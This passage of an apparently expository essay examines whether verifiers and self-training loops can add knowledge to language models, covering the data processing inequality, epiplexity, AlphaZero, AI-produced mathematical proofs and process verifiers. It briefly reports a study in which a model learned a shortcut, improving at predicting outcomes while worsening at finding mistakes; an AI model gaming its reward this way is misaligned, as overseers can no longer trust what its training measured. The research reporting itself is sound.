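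Two later papers use linear regression to explain where the improvement comes from. A simplified example with a single number shows the idea. Suppose the true value is 12 and a model estimates it at 10. The model generates values by adding random noise to its estimate, a verifier accepts those between 11 and 13, and the average of the accepted values becomes the new estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the verifier accepts about 15 percent of the values. These are spread almost evenly between 11 and 13, so the new estimate is 11.97. The model generated every value, but the estimate moved close to the true value because the verifier's range is centered on it.

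The result depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the verifier accepts only about 2 percent of the values. Most of these lie just above 11, near the old estimate, so the new estimate is only 11.19. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, prove similar results for regression with many variables and a verifier that measures errors exactly. If the noise is small compared with the model's error, the verifier tends to accept examples that the model already fits well, and training on them improves it less. If the noise is much larger than the verifier's tolerance, and enough examples pass, one round of training multiplies the squared error inherited from the original model by a factor on the order of (tolerance/noise)⁴. Repeated rounds shrink this error geometrically. But too much noise does harm, partly because fewer examples pass.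 Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to the sampling temperature of a language model, which controls how varied its answers are.

They also find that when training updates only some of the parameters, tightening the check's tolerance reduces the error at first but then increases it, because too few examples remain. The value of passing answers for training therefore depends on their number as well as their accuracy.

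Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier that accepts examples close enough to the predictions of its own parameter vector θ_c, which may differ from the true vector θ\*. One round of filtering reduces the random error in the model's estimate but can add systematic error from the verifier. The model improves when the reduction is larger than the added error. Over many rounds, if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the estimate converges to θ_c, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the value the estimate converges to.

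In the one-number example with the smaller noise, the second and third rounds give 11.47 and 11.63, and further rounds approach 12, the middle of the accepted range. If the verifier accepted values from 11.5 to 13.5 instead, the estimates would approach 12.5. This biased verifier would still improve a weak model that started at 10, but it would make a better model that started at 11.8 worse.

Yi and colleagues saw part of this pattern in an image generator. They trained it on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own best outputs, as judged by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images. The retrained generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images. Retraining without the verifier severely degraded the generator,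 and with weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. The generator never trained on most of the 60,000 images but learned about them through the verifier's scores of its outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that verifiers add no knowledge.

The same results give some support to the import claim, since in the long run the model ends up with what the verifier contains. But this limit need not be low. If θ_c equals θ\*, repeated rounds converge to the truth, even when the original data were too few to reveal it. An exact check, such as a proof checker, can accept correct answers that the people who wrote it never knew. It is less clear how far the regression results apply to language models, which have no single true parameter vector to converge to.

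### Verdicts compared with demonstrations

If a teacher showed the model the correct password instead of judging its attempts, the model would get all 10 bits at once, as much as from about 900 verdicts at 0.011 bits each. In general, according to the essay *bits per sample*, a shown answer with probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits, while a verdict gives at most H(p). The difference is greatest when the model rarely succeeds, and the essay takes this to explain why RLVR seems only to draw out abilities that the base model already has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that its author at first accepted this kind of reasoning, but then found the growing successes of reinforcement learning hard to explain.

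Part of the explanation may be that many of the bits in a demonstration are of no use. If a question has many correct answers, a demonstration y carries

log₂(1/p(y)) = log₂(1/s) + log₂(s/p(y)) bits.

A model that learns by imitation has to fit both terms. The first is the information that separates correct answers from wrong ones. The second only identifies which correct answer the teacher happened to write, including its wording and unnecessary steps.

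*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that imitating correct solutions can score worse than training against a verifier. It compares methods that imitate n correct solutions from an expert with methods that receive n verdicts on the base model's own attempts. The model may write up to T tokens and earns one point for each token left when it reaches the correct answer. If correct solutions vary enough in how many tokens they take to reach the answer, every imitation method can fall short of the best achievable score by on the order of T/√n in the worst case. A simple method that trains a verifier on the n verdicts, then trains the model against it, falls short by at most the order of T/n. If T and n are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants and logarithms.

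The second result requires the base model to have a reasonable chance of producing attempts that score slightly better than its average. Verdicts can then identify the better attempts, and training can make them more common. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not establish any advantage for verdicts in that case.

Setlur and colleagues tested the theory by training GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to produce a hidden five-token sequence. They compared reinforcement learning with imitation of the base model's own filtered outputs, which they collected by sampling until it succeeded. Reinforcement learning did better, and its lead grew as they increased both the token budget and the training data. Imitation copies slow solutions along with fast ones, whereas the reward favors the fast ones. But imitation did better when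 the base model's solutions varied little, mainly because the trained verifier had become less accurate.

In Cheng and colleagues' theory, training on a teacher's demonstrations also reinforces only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, while reinforcement learning reinforces every strategy that works on the training questions. In their experiments, demonstrations from a large Qwen model made a Gemma model worse on every non-mathematical task tested. A smaller Qwen model lost less from the same demonstrations, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it did better than the Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning.

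## Whether computation without new data can add knowledge

The main argument for the import claim rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Processing data cannot increase the information that the data carry about their source.
2. A closed loop, in which a model trains only on its own outputs, does nothing except process what the model already has.
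3. The model therefore leaves the loop with no more information about its subject than it had at the start.
4. A model cannot gain a capability without gaining information.
5. A closed loop therefore adds no capability.

Nobody disputes the theorem, but the argument can still fail because a real training loop may take in outside information, or because a new capability may not require new information.

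### The data processing inequality

The entropy H(X) of an unknown quantity X measures, in bits, how uncertain X is. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to training. X is the structure that the model should learn, such as whatever makes an answer correct. D is the training data, and Z is the trained model. Training computes Z from D and some random numbers R, which have no connection to X. If Z depends on X only through D, then

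I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that D and Z together carry about X in either order:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has D. It is zero because all of Z's information about X came from D. Since I(X; D | Z) cannot be negative, I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D).

Suppose X is the ten-bit password from the previous section, and D is a note with its first four bits. Then I(X; D) is 4 bits, and 64 passwords remain possible. A model trained on the note can guess the password with probability 1/64 at best. Training it on a million of its own guesses will not improve its chances, because the guesses don't depend on the other six bits.

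In a closed loop, the same reasoning applies to every round. Model Z_{t+1} trains on data generated by model Z_t, so I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t). Li and colleagues tested such a loop with a judge model, which they trained to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and to decide whether a response provided it. Each new version trained on the previous version's judgments. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them in every round, until it rejected almost all of them. The inequality alone does not predict this decline, since it allows the information to stay constant. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to finite samples and imperfect training.

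*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) derives a more gradual limit. If p_t is the distribution in round t, the learnable gain from the next round is

C_t = KL(p_{t+1} ‖ p_t) + H(p_{t+1}) − H(p_t).

If each round moves the distribution no further than the last, and the change in entropy does not grow, the gain never increases. If both changes go to zero, so does the gain. The paper argues that these changes shrink in closed loops because the model trains only on its own outputs, and that new data can restore the gain. But the proposition assumes this shrinking and does not prove that it happens in every loop without new data. It may not happen in a loop that runs a long search for each new training example.

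### When the verifier knows something the data do not

Most successful training loops are not closed. Li and colleagues write S for an external signal, such as a test suite, a software environment or a fixed judge, that affects which outputs the model learns from. The model now depends on both D and S, and the limit becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

The last term is the information about X that the signal adds to the data. In the password example, a login system that accepts or rejects guesses can supply the six missing bits. The theorem still holds, but the second step of the argument fails because the loop also takes in information the model did not have.

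The signal must also stay independent of the model. If the judge changes along with the model, as in the experiment above, the system becomes a closed loop again. Li and colleagues cite a system Anthropic built for long-running tasks, in which one agent proposes solutions and a separate, unchanging agent evaluates them. This system did much better than a single agent doing both jobs.

The source of the evaluator's information is less clear. If a fixed judge learned only from the same data D, it provides no information about X beyond D, and I(X; S | D) is zero. Such a judge could help a model retain or recover information in D, but by this formula, it could not give the model information about X that D lacks.

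The formula also implies that a verifier supplies no information when the task is to find the prime factors of 8,051. Only one pair of primes has this product, so the question already determines the answer, and the entropy of the answer given the question is zero. Yet a model that could not name the factors can search for them with a verifier that multiplies each guess and compares the product with 8,051. It can then train on the answer it finds, 83 × 97.

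A proof checker's verdict also follows from the proof and the rules of logic, and a large model's training text already contains those rules. Li and colleagues list proof checkers among the external signals that make synthetic data effective. But by their definition, the loop remains closed when the checker's rules are already in D, and training with the checker still works. In these cases the fourth step fails, because the model gains a capability without gaining information in Shannon's sense.

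*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* defends the view that closed loops stall, but it accepts part of this point. It distinguishes the information in a set of observations from a system's access to it. New observations change the information itself. More computation can improve the system's access without violating the inequality.

With a longer password, the difference can be very large. Suppose a model has a file with an encrypted copy of a 100-bit password, made by a known method that is easy to run forwards but hard to reverse. If only one password matches the copy, the file contains all 100 bits in Shannon's sense, because his theory counts everything that follows from the available data, however long it takes to work out. But finding the password by trial could take about 10^30 attempts, so in practice the model can learn almost nothing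 about it from the file.

### Information for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information that accounts for the computation needed to extract it. The paper starts from a paradox. In the standard theories, a deterministic calculation f cannot create information. Shannon entropy satisfies H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, satisfies K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. Yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and training on synthetic data can improve models.

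Their solution is to limit the observer's computing time to T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that time, let P\* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term, |P\*|, is the length of the program in bits. Finzi and colleagues call it the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), and it measures the structure an observer can learn. The second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program. They call this the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), and it measures what still looks random to the observer.

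A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity, because a short program predicts it completely. A million coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than guessing. English text has more epiplexity, since a program that predicts it well must include a lot of vocabulary, grammar and facts.

Under this definition, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can tell from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy rises by more than

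n − k − nε − c,

where ε is the small advantage that a fast program might have in telling the two apart, and c is a constant. If a generator turns 256 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits, but the time-bounded entropy rises to almost a million. The result depends on the existence of secure generators, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

This theorem concerns only the random part. The generator's output has almost no epiplexity, so a model would learn nothing useful from it. Finzi and colleagues turned to experiments with cellular automata for evidence that computation can also create structure. These automata are rows of cells, each on or off, with a rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules.

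They used rows of 64 cells, ran each rule for 48 steps, and trained language models of many sizes to predict the final row from the starting row. They then estimated how much the models had learned on a dataset of 100 million tokens. Adding up how far a model's prediction error during training lies above its final value gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, so a long, large fall in error means that the model learned a lot. They instead used a more rigorous method, training a second model to learn from the first and adding up the differences between their predictions.

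The three rules they compared look equally simple:

- In rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state. After 48 steps the row is the starting row moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.
- In rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbor's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbor is on. The models made no progress at all. The data had the maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity.
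- In rule 54, a cell switches state whenever at least one neighbor is on. The models kept improving slowly as they received more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity.

The rules are equally long and took the same amount of computation, so the extra structure under rule 54 came from running the rule. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can learn to recognize them.

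A second experiment suggests why an observer would need to learn more than the rule. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that first wrote out every fourth row. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity at first rose with more computing power. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step models did better, and epiplexity suddenly dropped. These models had probably learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. The direct models did not have enough computation to do this, so they had to learn many facts about how the patterns behave. This knowledge substitutes for computation, so an observer with unlimited time would not need it.

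Finzi and colleagues stress that structure is not necessarily useful, but one of their experiments links structure to usefulness. They trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the position before the moves. Reordering the records adds no information in Shannon's sense. The second order is harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position, and it led to higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, models from both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder order were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

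Models can also learn methods that the source of their data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. To predict well, the model had to estimate the missing part from the sequence so far. The program that generated the data never did this, because it had the whole table. This is evidence that a model trained to match its data can learn more than what went into producing the data.

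These results weaken the import claim's main argument, but they leave a gap in the theory. Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can create apparent randomness. They do not prove that it can create large amounts of learnable structure, though their experiments on small models support this conjecture. They do prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the length of the data, but this lower bound grows very slowly.

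### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that taught itself board games, is an older and much larger test. It started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings, and it used no human games. The network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used these estimates to look ahead. The program played against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the result of the game. The improved network made the next round of searches better.

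The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaZero beat the strongest programs in three games: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and its own predecessor AlphaGo Zero in Go. All three programs already played better than any human. The same design worked for every game, but each network played well only the game it had trained on.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining almost 900 times fewer positions per second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports about 80,000 for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero could win with fewer because its network had learned which moves were worth examining.

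As Finzi and colleagues point out, the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's networks had tens of millions of parameters. A short program could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but the time needed grows exponentially with board size. The network's knowledge of openings, tactics and piece values makes up for computation that would take too long to run, just as knowledge of moving patterns did under rule 54.

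The data processing inequality holds for AlphaZero, but it does not help explain how training improved its play. The rules determine the best move in every position, so given the rules, the uncertainty about good play is zero both before and after training. This measure therefore does not distinguish a network that plays at random from one that beats Stockfish.

### What counts as an import

Whether AlphaZero refutes the import claim depends on what counts as an import. If an import is data about good play, such as expert games, AlphaZero used none, and the claim is false for board games.

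The rules and the learning algorithm that people designed were both necessary, and a defender of the claim could count the rules, or the two together, as the import. Neither changed during training, though, which began with the network playing at random. They made improvement possible, but most of what the network had learned by the end was not in the code people wrote. If such a small starting point counts as the import, the claim no longer limits what a loop can achieve without further data.

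AlphaZero worked out the result of each game from the moves and the rules, without outside contact. The defender could instead count each result as an import, as Tan and colleagues do with a verifier's rulings, but then a student who does long division also imports the answer. The claim would be true of every loop that calculates anything, so it would no longer support the conclusion that progress stops when outside data run out.

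A stricter definition avoids this problem. A signal is an import if the loop could not have calculated it from what it already contained, even with unlimited time. By this definition, a thermometer reading is an import, and so is a user's opinion of an essay. The result of a chess game is not an import, and neither is a proof checker's output once the loop contains the rules of logic.

Some verifiers fall in between. In the pens example, the question already implies everything in the answer key. The key supplies computation rather than information, because someone did the calculation in advance, and a loop with more computing power could do without it. A program's test suite often supplies both. One test might check that a list is in order, which follows from the definition of sorting. Another might check that customers with unpaid bills come first, which is a company preference that no amount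 of computation would reveal.

Under the stricter definition, the import claim is false for games and for much of mathematics, where the rules determine what is correct. It remains plausible where correctness depends on what people want or on facts about the world. Even in mathematics, a self-improvement loop needs enough computing power and a method that finds useful results, and outside data can be a more efficient way to make progress.

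### Proofs that nobody had written

AlphaZero worked in small worlds with fixed rules. In 2026, language models produced comparable evidence in research mathematics, including a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which formulas are hard to compute.

The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the entries of a table of numbers. The determinant adds up many products of entries, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. The permanent adds up the same products with only plus signs. There are fast methods for the determinant, and the conjecture implies that there are none for the permanent. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof from Anthropic shows that for an n × n table, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

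2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

operations, for some constant c and large enough n. The exponent of n itself grows with n, so the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Before this, nobody had proved a bound for the permanent above roughly n² log n, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Less than four hours later, OpenAI released a proof that used a different approach. The Lean versions are about 73,000 and 440,000 lines long.

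The models must have worked out these proofs. No training text could have contained them unless someone had kept one secret for decades, and Lean did not contain them, since it only checks the steps it is given.

In another case, the result contradicted a conjecture held by many computer scientists, that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices could come arbitrarily close to n². William Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, reports that OpenAI first found a method with an exponent of 2.25. In November it then proved that methods using only the four arithmetic operations need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch writes that the possibility of such a proof had never occurred to him. A model that only repeated the most common opinion in its training text would probably not have reached this answer.

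A sceptic can point out that the proofs relied on old techniques. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of an existing tool, Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument settles one, and diagonalization, which Fortnow surveyed in 2000, settles the other. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* makes a similar observation about an OpenAI proof that extends a theorem Yuen published in 2016. The proof begins where Yuen's 2016 paper stopped and uses techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably already knew between them.

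This supports the view that the models combined existing knowledge, but not the view that such combining can achieve little. Human mathematicians also work mainly by combining and adapting known techniques, and the techniques in these proofs had been available for years. Combining known techniques can evidently answer questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades.

The proofs are weaker evidence about training, because they do not show whether the model's ability came from the mathematics in its pre-training text, from reinforcement learning with a verifier, or from the amount of computation spent on the problem. Yuen had given the same problem to an earlier model, GPT 5.5, a month before and reports that it did not get very far. The published mathematics had hardly changed in that time, so something about the newer system or its use made the difference, but the comparison does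 not show what. A model can also find a proof through a long search without changing its parameters. The proof adds to what people know, but the model improves only if it trains on the proof or keeps it for later use.

Successful proofs are also weak evidence of how often the method fails. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten proofs on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and each proof cost less than $2,000 in computation. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

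People still chose the questions, and they have to decide whether a formal statement means what they intended. 新智元 points out that Lean verifies each step of a proof but cannot detect whether someone left out a condition or changed a definition when translating the theorem. Even on the strict definition, what a mathematician means by a theorem is an import, although whether the theorem follows from the axioms is not.

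### What computation cannot supply

Some mathematical questions have answers that the usual axioms cannot prove. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a simple computer with n internal states can take before it stops, starting with blank memory. Aaronson (2026) reports a proof that the value of BB(230) is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A loop that trains against a proof checker for ZFC could therefore never be rewarded for proving the right value, however long it ran. It would need a stronger axiom, whose truth the existing axioms cannot establish.

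For most purposes, the more important limit concerns contingent facts, or facts that could have been otherwise. The ten-bit password is contingent because logic alone does not determine it, unlike the factors of 8,051. The data processing inequality applies in full to contingent facts, so if the information in the loop leaves several possibilities open, further processing cannot reveal which one is real.

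How much a model can learn without new data depends on what the loop's existing data imply, which may be more than anyone has noticed. For example, a model could work out the year of an undated letter from the prices and events the letter mentions, even if no historian had done so. It would learn a contingent fact by computation, but only because the loop's data already contained the evidence.

Many physical facts can be computed in principle but not always in practice. An alloy's melting point follows from the laws of physics and the alloy's composition, so a perfect simulation could predict it. When the available simulations need too much computing power or are too inaccurate, a laboratory has to measure it. More computing power and better methods can make it possible to compute some of these facts instead of measuring them. But they can't reveal the composition of a particular piece of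 metal, which somebody has to test or look up.

Much of AI research can be done by computation without new data. When researchers test whether a new training method lowers a small network's error, the code, the data and the random numbers determine the result, apart from small hardware effects. A system that already has these can keep generating such evidence for as long as it has computing power. It cannot find out this way whether people will like the resulting model, or what happened after its data ended. A model with data up to June can estimate from the polls who will win an election in November, but it needs a report of the result to know who won.

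## Checking partial answers, and when checking becomes generating

If a verifier can recognize the answer to a question, a very simple program can find that answer, given enough time. The program submits every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, to an outcome verifier, which judges only complete answers, so it eventually reaches any finite answer that the verifier accepts. The program contains no information about the subject, so only the verifier distinguishes the answer from the other strings.

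Blind enumeration of this kind is far too slow for most purposes. Two symbols can form about a million strings of length 20, and more strings of length 300 than there are atoms in the observable universe. A trained model shortens the search by trying plausible strings first. A verifier can shorten it much further if it can judge unfinished answers.

### Judging one token at a time

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study verifiers that judge prefixes, which are the beginnings of answers. Their process verifier V accepts a prefix s if it can still become a correct answer:

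V(s) = 1 if there is a continuation s′ such that s followed by s′ is correct, and 0 otherwise.

In their simplest example, exactly one string of D bits is correct, and the generator picks each bit by tossing a fair coin. They compare two methods:

- Whole-string rejection sampling generates all D bits and then checks the result. A string is correct with probability 1/2^D, so the method needs 2^D strings on average. Each string takes D calls to the generator, which makes 2^D × D calls in total.
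- Tokenwise rejection sampling checks after every bit. If the verifier rejects the prefix, the method draws the last bit again. Each bit takes two draws on average, which makes 2D calls in total.

For D = 20, the first method takes about 21 million calls and the second takes 40. One more bit would more than double the first count and add two calls to the second.

The difference comes from how much information each verdict gives. A complete 20-bit guess passes about once in a million tries, so its verdict gives only about 0.00002 bits. A prefix with one new bit passes half the time, so its verdict gives a full bit.

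With a perfect process verifier, a plain list of tokens can replace the generator. At each position, a program tries the tokens in turn and keeps the first one the verifier accepts. This takes at most |Σ| × D queries, where |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary and D is now the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the maximum is 100 million queries, compared with 10^5,000 possible strings. The verifier still only accepts or rejects candidates, consistent with the claim that verifiers only select. But the candidates are single tokens that contain no information about the problem, so the verdicts alone determine the answer.

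Tokenwise checking also changes the relative probabilities of correct answers, whereas filtering complete answers preserves them. Suppose a model generates three uniformly random bits, and every string except 111 is correct. Filtering gives each of the seven correct strings a probability of 1/7. Tokenwise sampling gives 110 a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/8 each, because the verifier rejects a 1 after 11, so the next bit must be 0. This distortion doesn't matter when any correct proof or program is acceptable.

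### Solving a problem with yes-or-no questions

Computer scientists call a similar procedure a reduction from search to decision. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C),

and suppose that a verifier can say only whether a solution exists once some of the variables are fixed. Four questions are enough to find one:

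1. Does the formula have a solution? Yes.
2. Does it have one with A true? Yes, so A stays true.
3. Does it have one with A and B both true? No, because A then requires C to be true and B requires it to be false. So B must be false.
4. Does it have one with A true, B false and C true? Yes, and this is the solution.

Solving a formula with 100 variables would take at most 101 questions, although there are about 10^30 ways to fill in the variables. This is possible because of a property called self-reducibility, which *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (2019) traces to work in the 1970s. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) explains that fixing some variables leaves a smaller formula whose solutions complete the partial solution. Asking whether a partial solution can be completed is therefore another satisfiability problem.

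Not every problem has this property. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) cites a theorem by Bellare and Goldwasser about problems whose solutions are easy to check. Unless two classes of extremely slow computations, called EE and NEE, are the same, some of these problems can't be solved efficiently just by asking whether a solution exists. Finding a solution efficiently this way would also require asking about partial solutions.

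### How hard it is to judge a prefix

One objection is that a perfect process verifier may be as hard to build as a program that solves the problem. Botta and colleagues support this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target. If the list is 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target is 17, checking the answer 3 + 14 takes one addition. But to judge the prefix "take 3, leave 5", a verifier must work out whether any of the remaining numbers, 8 and 14, add up to the 14 still needed, which is a smaller knapsack problem.

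They prove that generating such answers is NP-hard, even though checking them is fast and the generator gives every string some probability. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A fast and perfect process verifier for knapsack would provide such a method, so relying on one moves the difficulty from the generator to the verifier.

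This objection is correct, but the claim that verifiers only select still fails. If the verifier now does the difficult part of the work, it contributes more than a choice among finished candidates. A knapsack verifier supplies only computation, so its verdicts are not imports in the strict sense, whereas verdicts on the first digits of a password would be.

Another of their theorems shows that the exact question a process verifier answers also matters. The task is to produce a string with an even number of 1s, but the generator can produce only one such string, whose first D − 1 bits are secret. Any method needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average, or about 524,000 for D = 20. A process verifier that checks only the evenness rule would not help, because every unfinished string can still be completed with an even number of 1s. To help, it would also have to take into account which strings the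 generator can produce.

For some rules, judging prefixes is easy. Programming languages and data formats have grammars, and software can block any token that would make the text ungrammatical. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, one such checker allows exactly the prefixes that can be completed to valid text. Using this checker to filter random tokens would generate grammatical programs, but the checker would have no influence on whether they did anything useful.

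### Learning to judge prefixes from final verdicts

A value function gives the average final reward that the base model would earn by continuing from a prefix. With pass-or-fail rewards, this is the probability of ending with a correct answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that computing it exactly is usually intractable, so researchers train a model to estimate it from sampled completions.

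*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes making the training labels by sampling several completions of a partial solution and calculating the fraction that reach the correct answer. If 4 of 16 do, the label is 0.25. A cruder method gives the label 1 if any completion succeeds. AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning was also a value function, learned from the results of finished games. A loop can therefore use its outcome verifier to train a process verifier, without anyone labelling the intermediate steps.

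Rare successes are still a problem here. In the 20-bit example, a completion from the correct first 15 bits succeeds once in 32 tries, but one from the start succeeds only about once in a million. Almost all the early labels would be zero, so learning the value function for a single isolated problem takes roughly as much search as it was supposed to avoid. The value function reduces search when a model learns it from problems it can already solve and applies it to new ones.

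Rewarding a step by its estimated value, the result expected after it, can also lead to a worse model, since the step then earns credit for how good the position already was. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that rewarding each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected result, leads to the same best model as rewarding the final outcome.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to labels from sampled completions: a model can reach a correct answer from an incorrect step. They instead trained models to find mistakes directly. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is correct. Only the final prediction earns a reward.

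Training on 3,200 solutions raised a small Qwen model's score at finding the first mistake in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The labels contained at most 3,200 bits and did not say where any mistake was, so the model had to learn on its own how bad steps led to bad answers. Training a similar model raised its score by 13.9 points with written reasoning but only 0.7 points without it.

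The method depends on a close connection between steps and outcomes. On agent tasks, where failure often comes from an action the agent never took, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. An older Qwen model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while it got worse at finding mistakes, which suggests it had learned a shortcut. Better judgment of steps also did little to help models choose among finished answers. When the small Qwen model picked the best of eight solutions, it was right 72.8 percent of the time before training and 73.3 percent after.

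*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much a learned verifier can help and what it takes to train one. Suppose a model gets each step right 10 percent of the time, whatever correct steps came before. Its chance of completing 20 steps is one in 10^20. If a perfect verifier checked each step, the model would need about 10 tries per step, or 200 in all. Balcan, Blum and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can provide a similar improvement, and that several models can take turns, each contributing the steps it is good at. Together, the models can then solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

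In their main setting, the verifier learns from an expert who points out the first wrong step. If the correct answer is an arbitrary string of L bits, the verifier makes on the order of L mistakes in the worst case before it learns the string. In that case, the knowledge comes from the expert's corrections, which largely fits the import claim.

But a verifier that learns general rules can judge many more answers than it has seen. Another of their examples is a puzzle in which a farmer must ferry items across a river, and some items cannot be left together. After at most one mistake per legal move, the verifier can judge any sequence of moves, including solutions the expert never considered. However, a legal move may make a solution impossible, and the large improvement in success rates requires the expert's standard of correctness to exclude such moves too.

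### Imperfect verifiers and backtracking

A learned verifier sometimes detects a mistake only after the model has generated several more tokens. Botta and colleagues therefore let the model backtrack. When the verifier rejects a prefix, the model erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the tokens it assigns the highest probability, and continues.

They first tested this on strings of nested brackets, using a small language model that had rarely seen square brackets in training. Their verifier was a single layer of weights that read the model's internal state and was trained on 792 strings. On prefixes where the model had made a mistake, ordinary sampling produced a correct string 33.1 percent of the time, and allowing up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised this to 92.1 percent. On 10,000 new prompts with many square brackets, up to four backtracks of four tokens reduced errors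 from 240 to about 179.

The gain was smaller on a more realistic task. Botta and colleagues asked CodeLlama, a language model for code, to write tests for a simple Python function, and measured the share of requested tests that were correct and distinct. It rose from 66.0 percent without a verifier to 71.4 percent with a trained one. An exact verifier reached only 71.9 percent, so better checking would have added little. This result does not contradict the theorem about perfect verifiers, because the model could backtrack only four times and did not try every token. Raising the limit to ten did not help, and they suspect that CodeLlama itself had become the bottleneck.

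Small errors in a value function can add up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which each token is *a*, *b* or *c*, and any string without a *c* is correct. If the value function overestimates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10 percent, tokenwise sampling chooses *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. In a string of 10,000 tokens, this gives about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, while chance would usually change the number by only about 50. All the strings are still correct, but most have a share of *a*'s that an accurate method would almost never produce.

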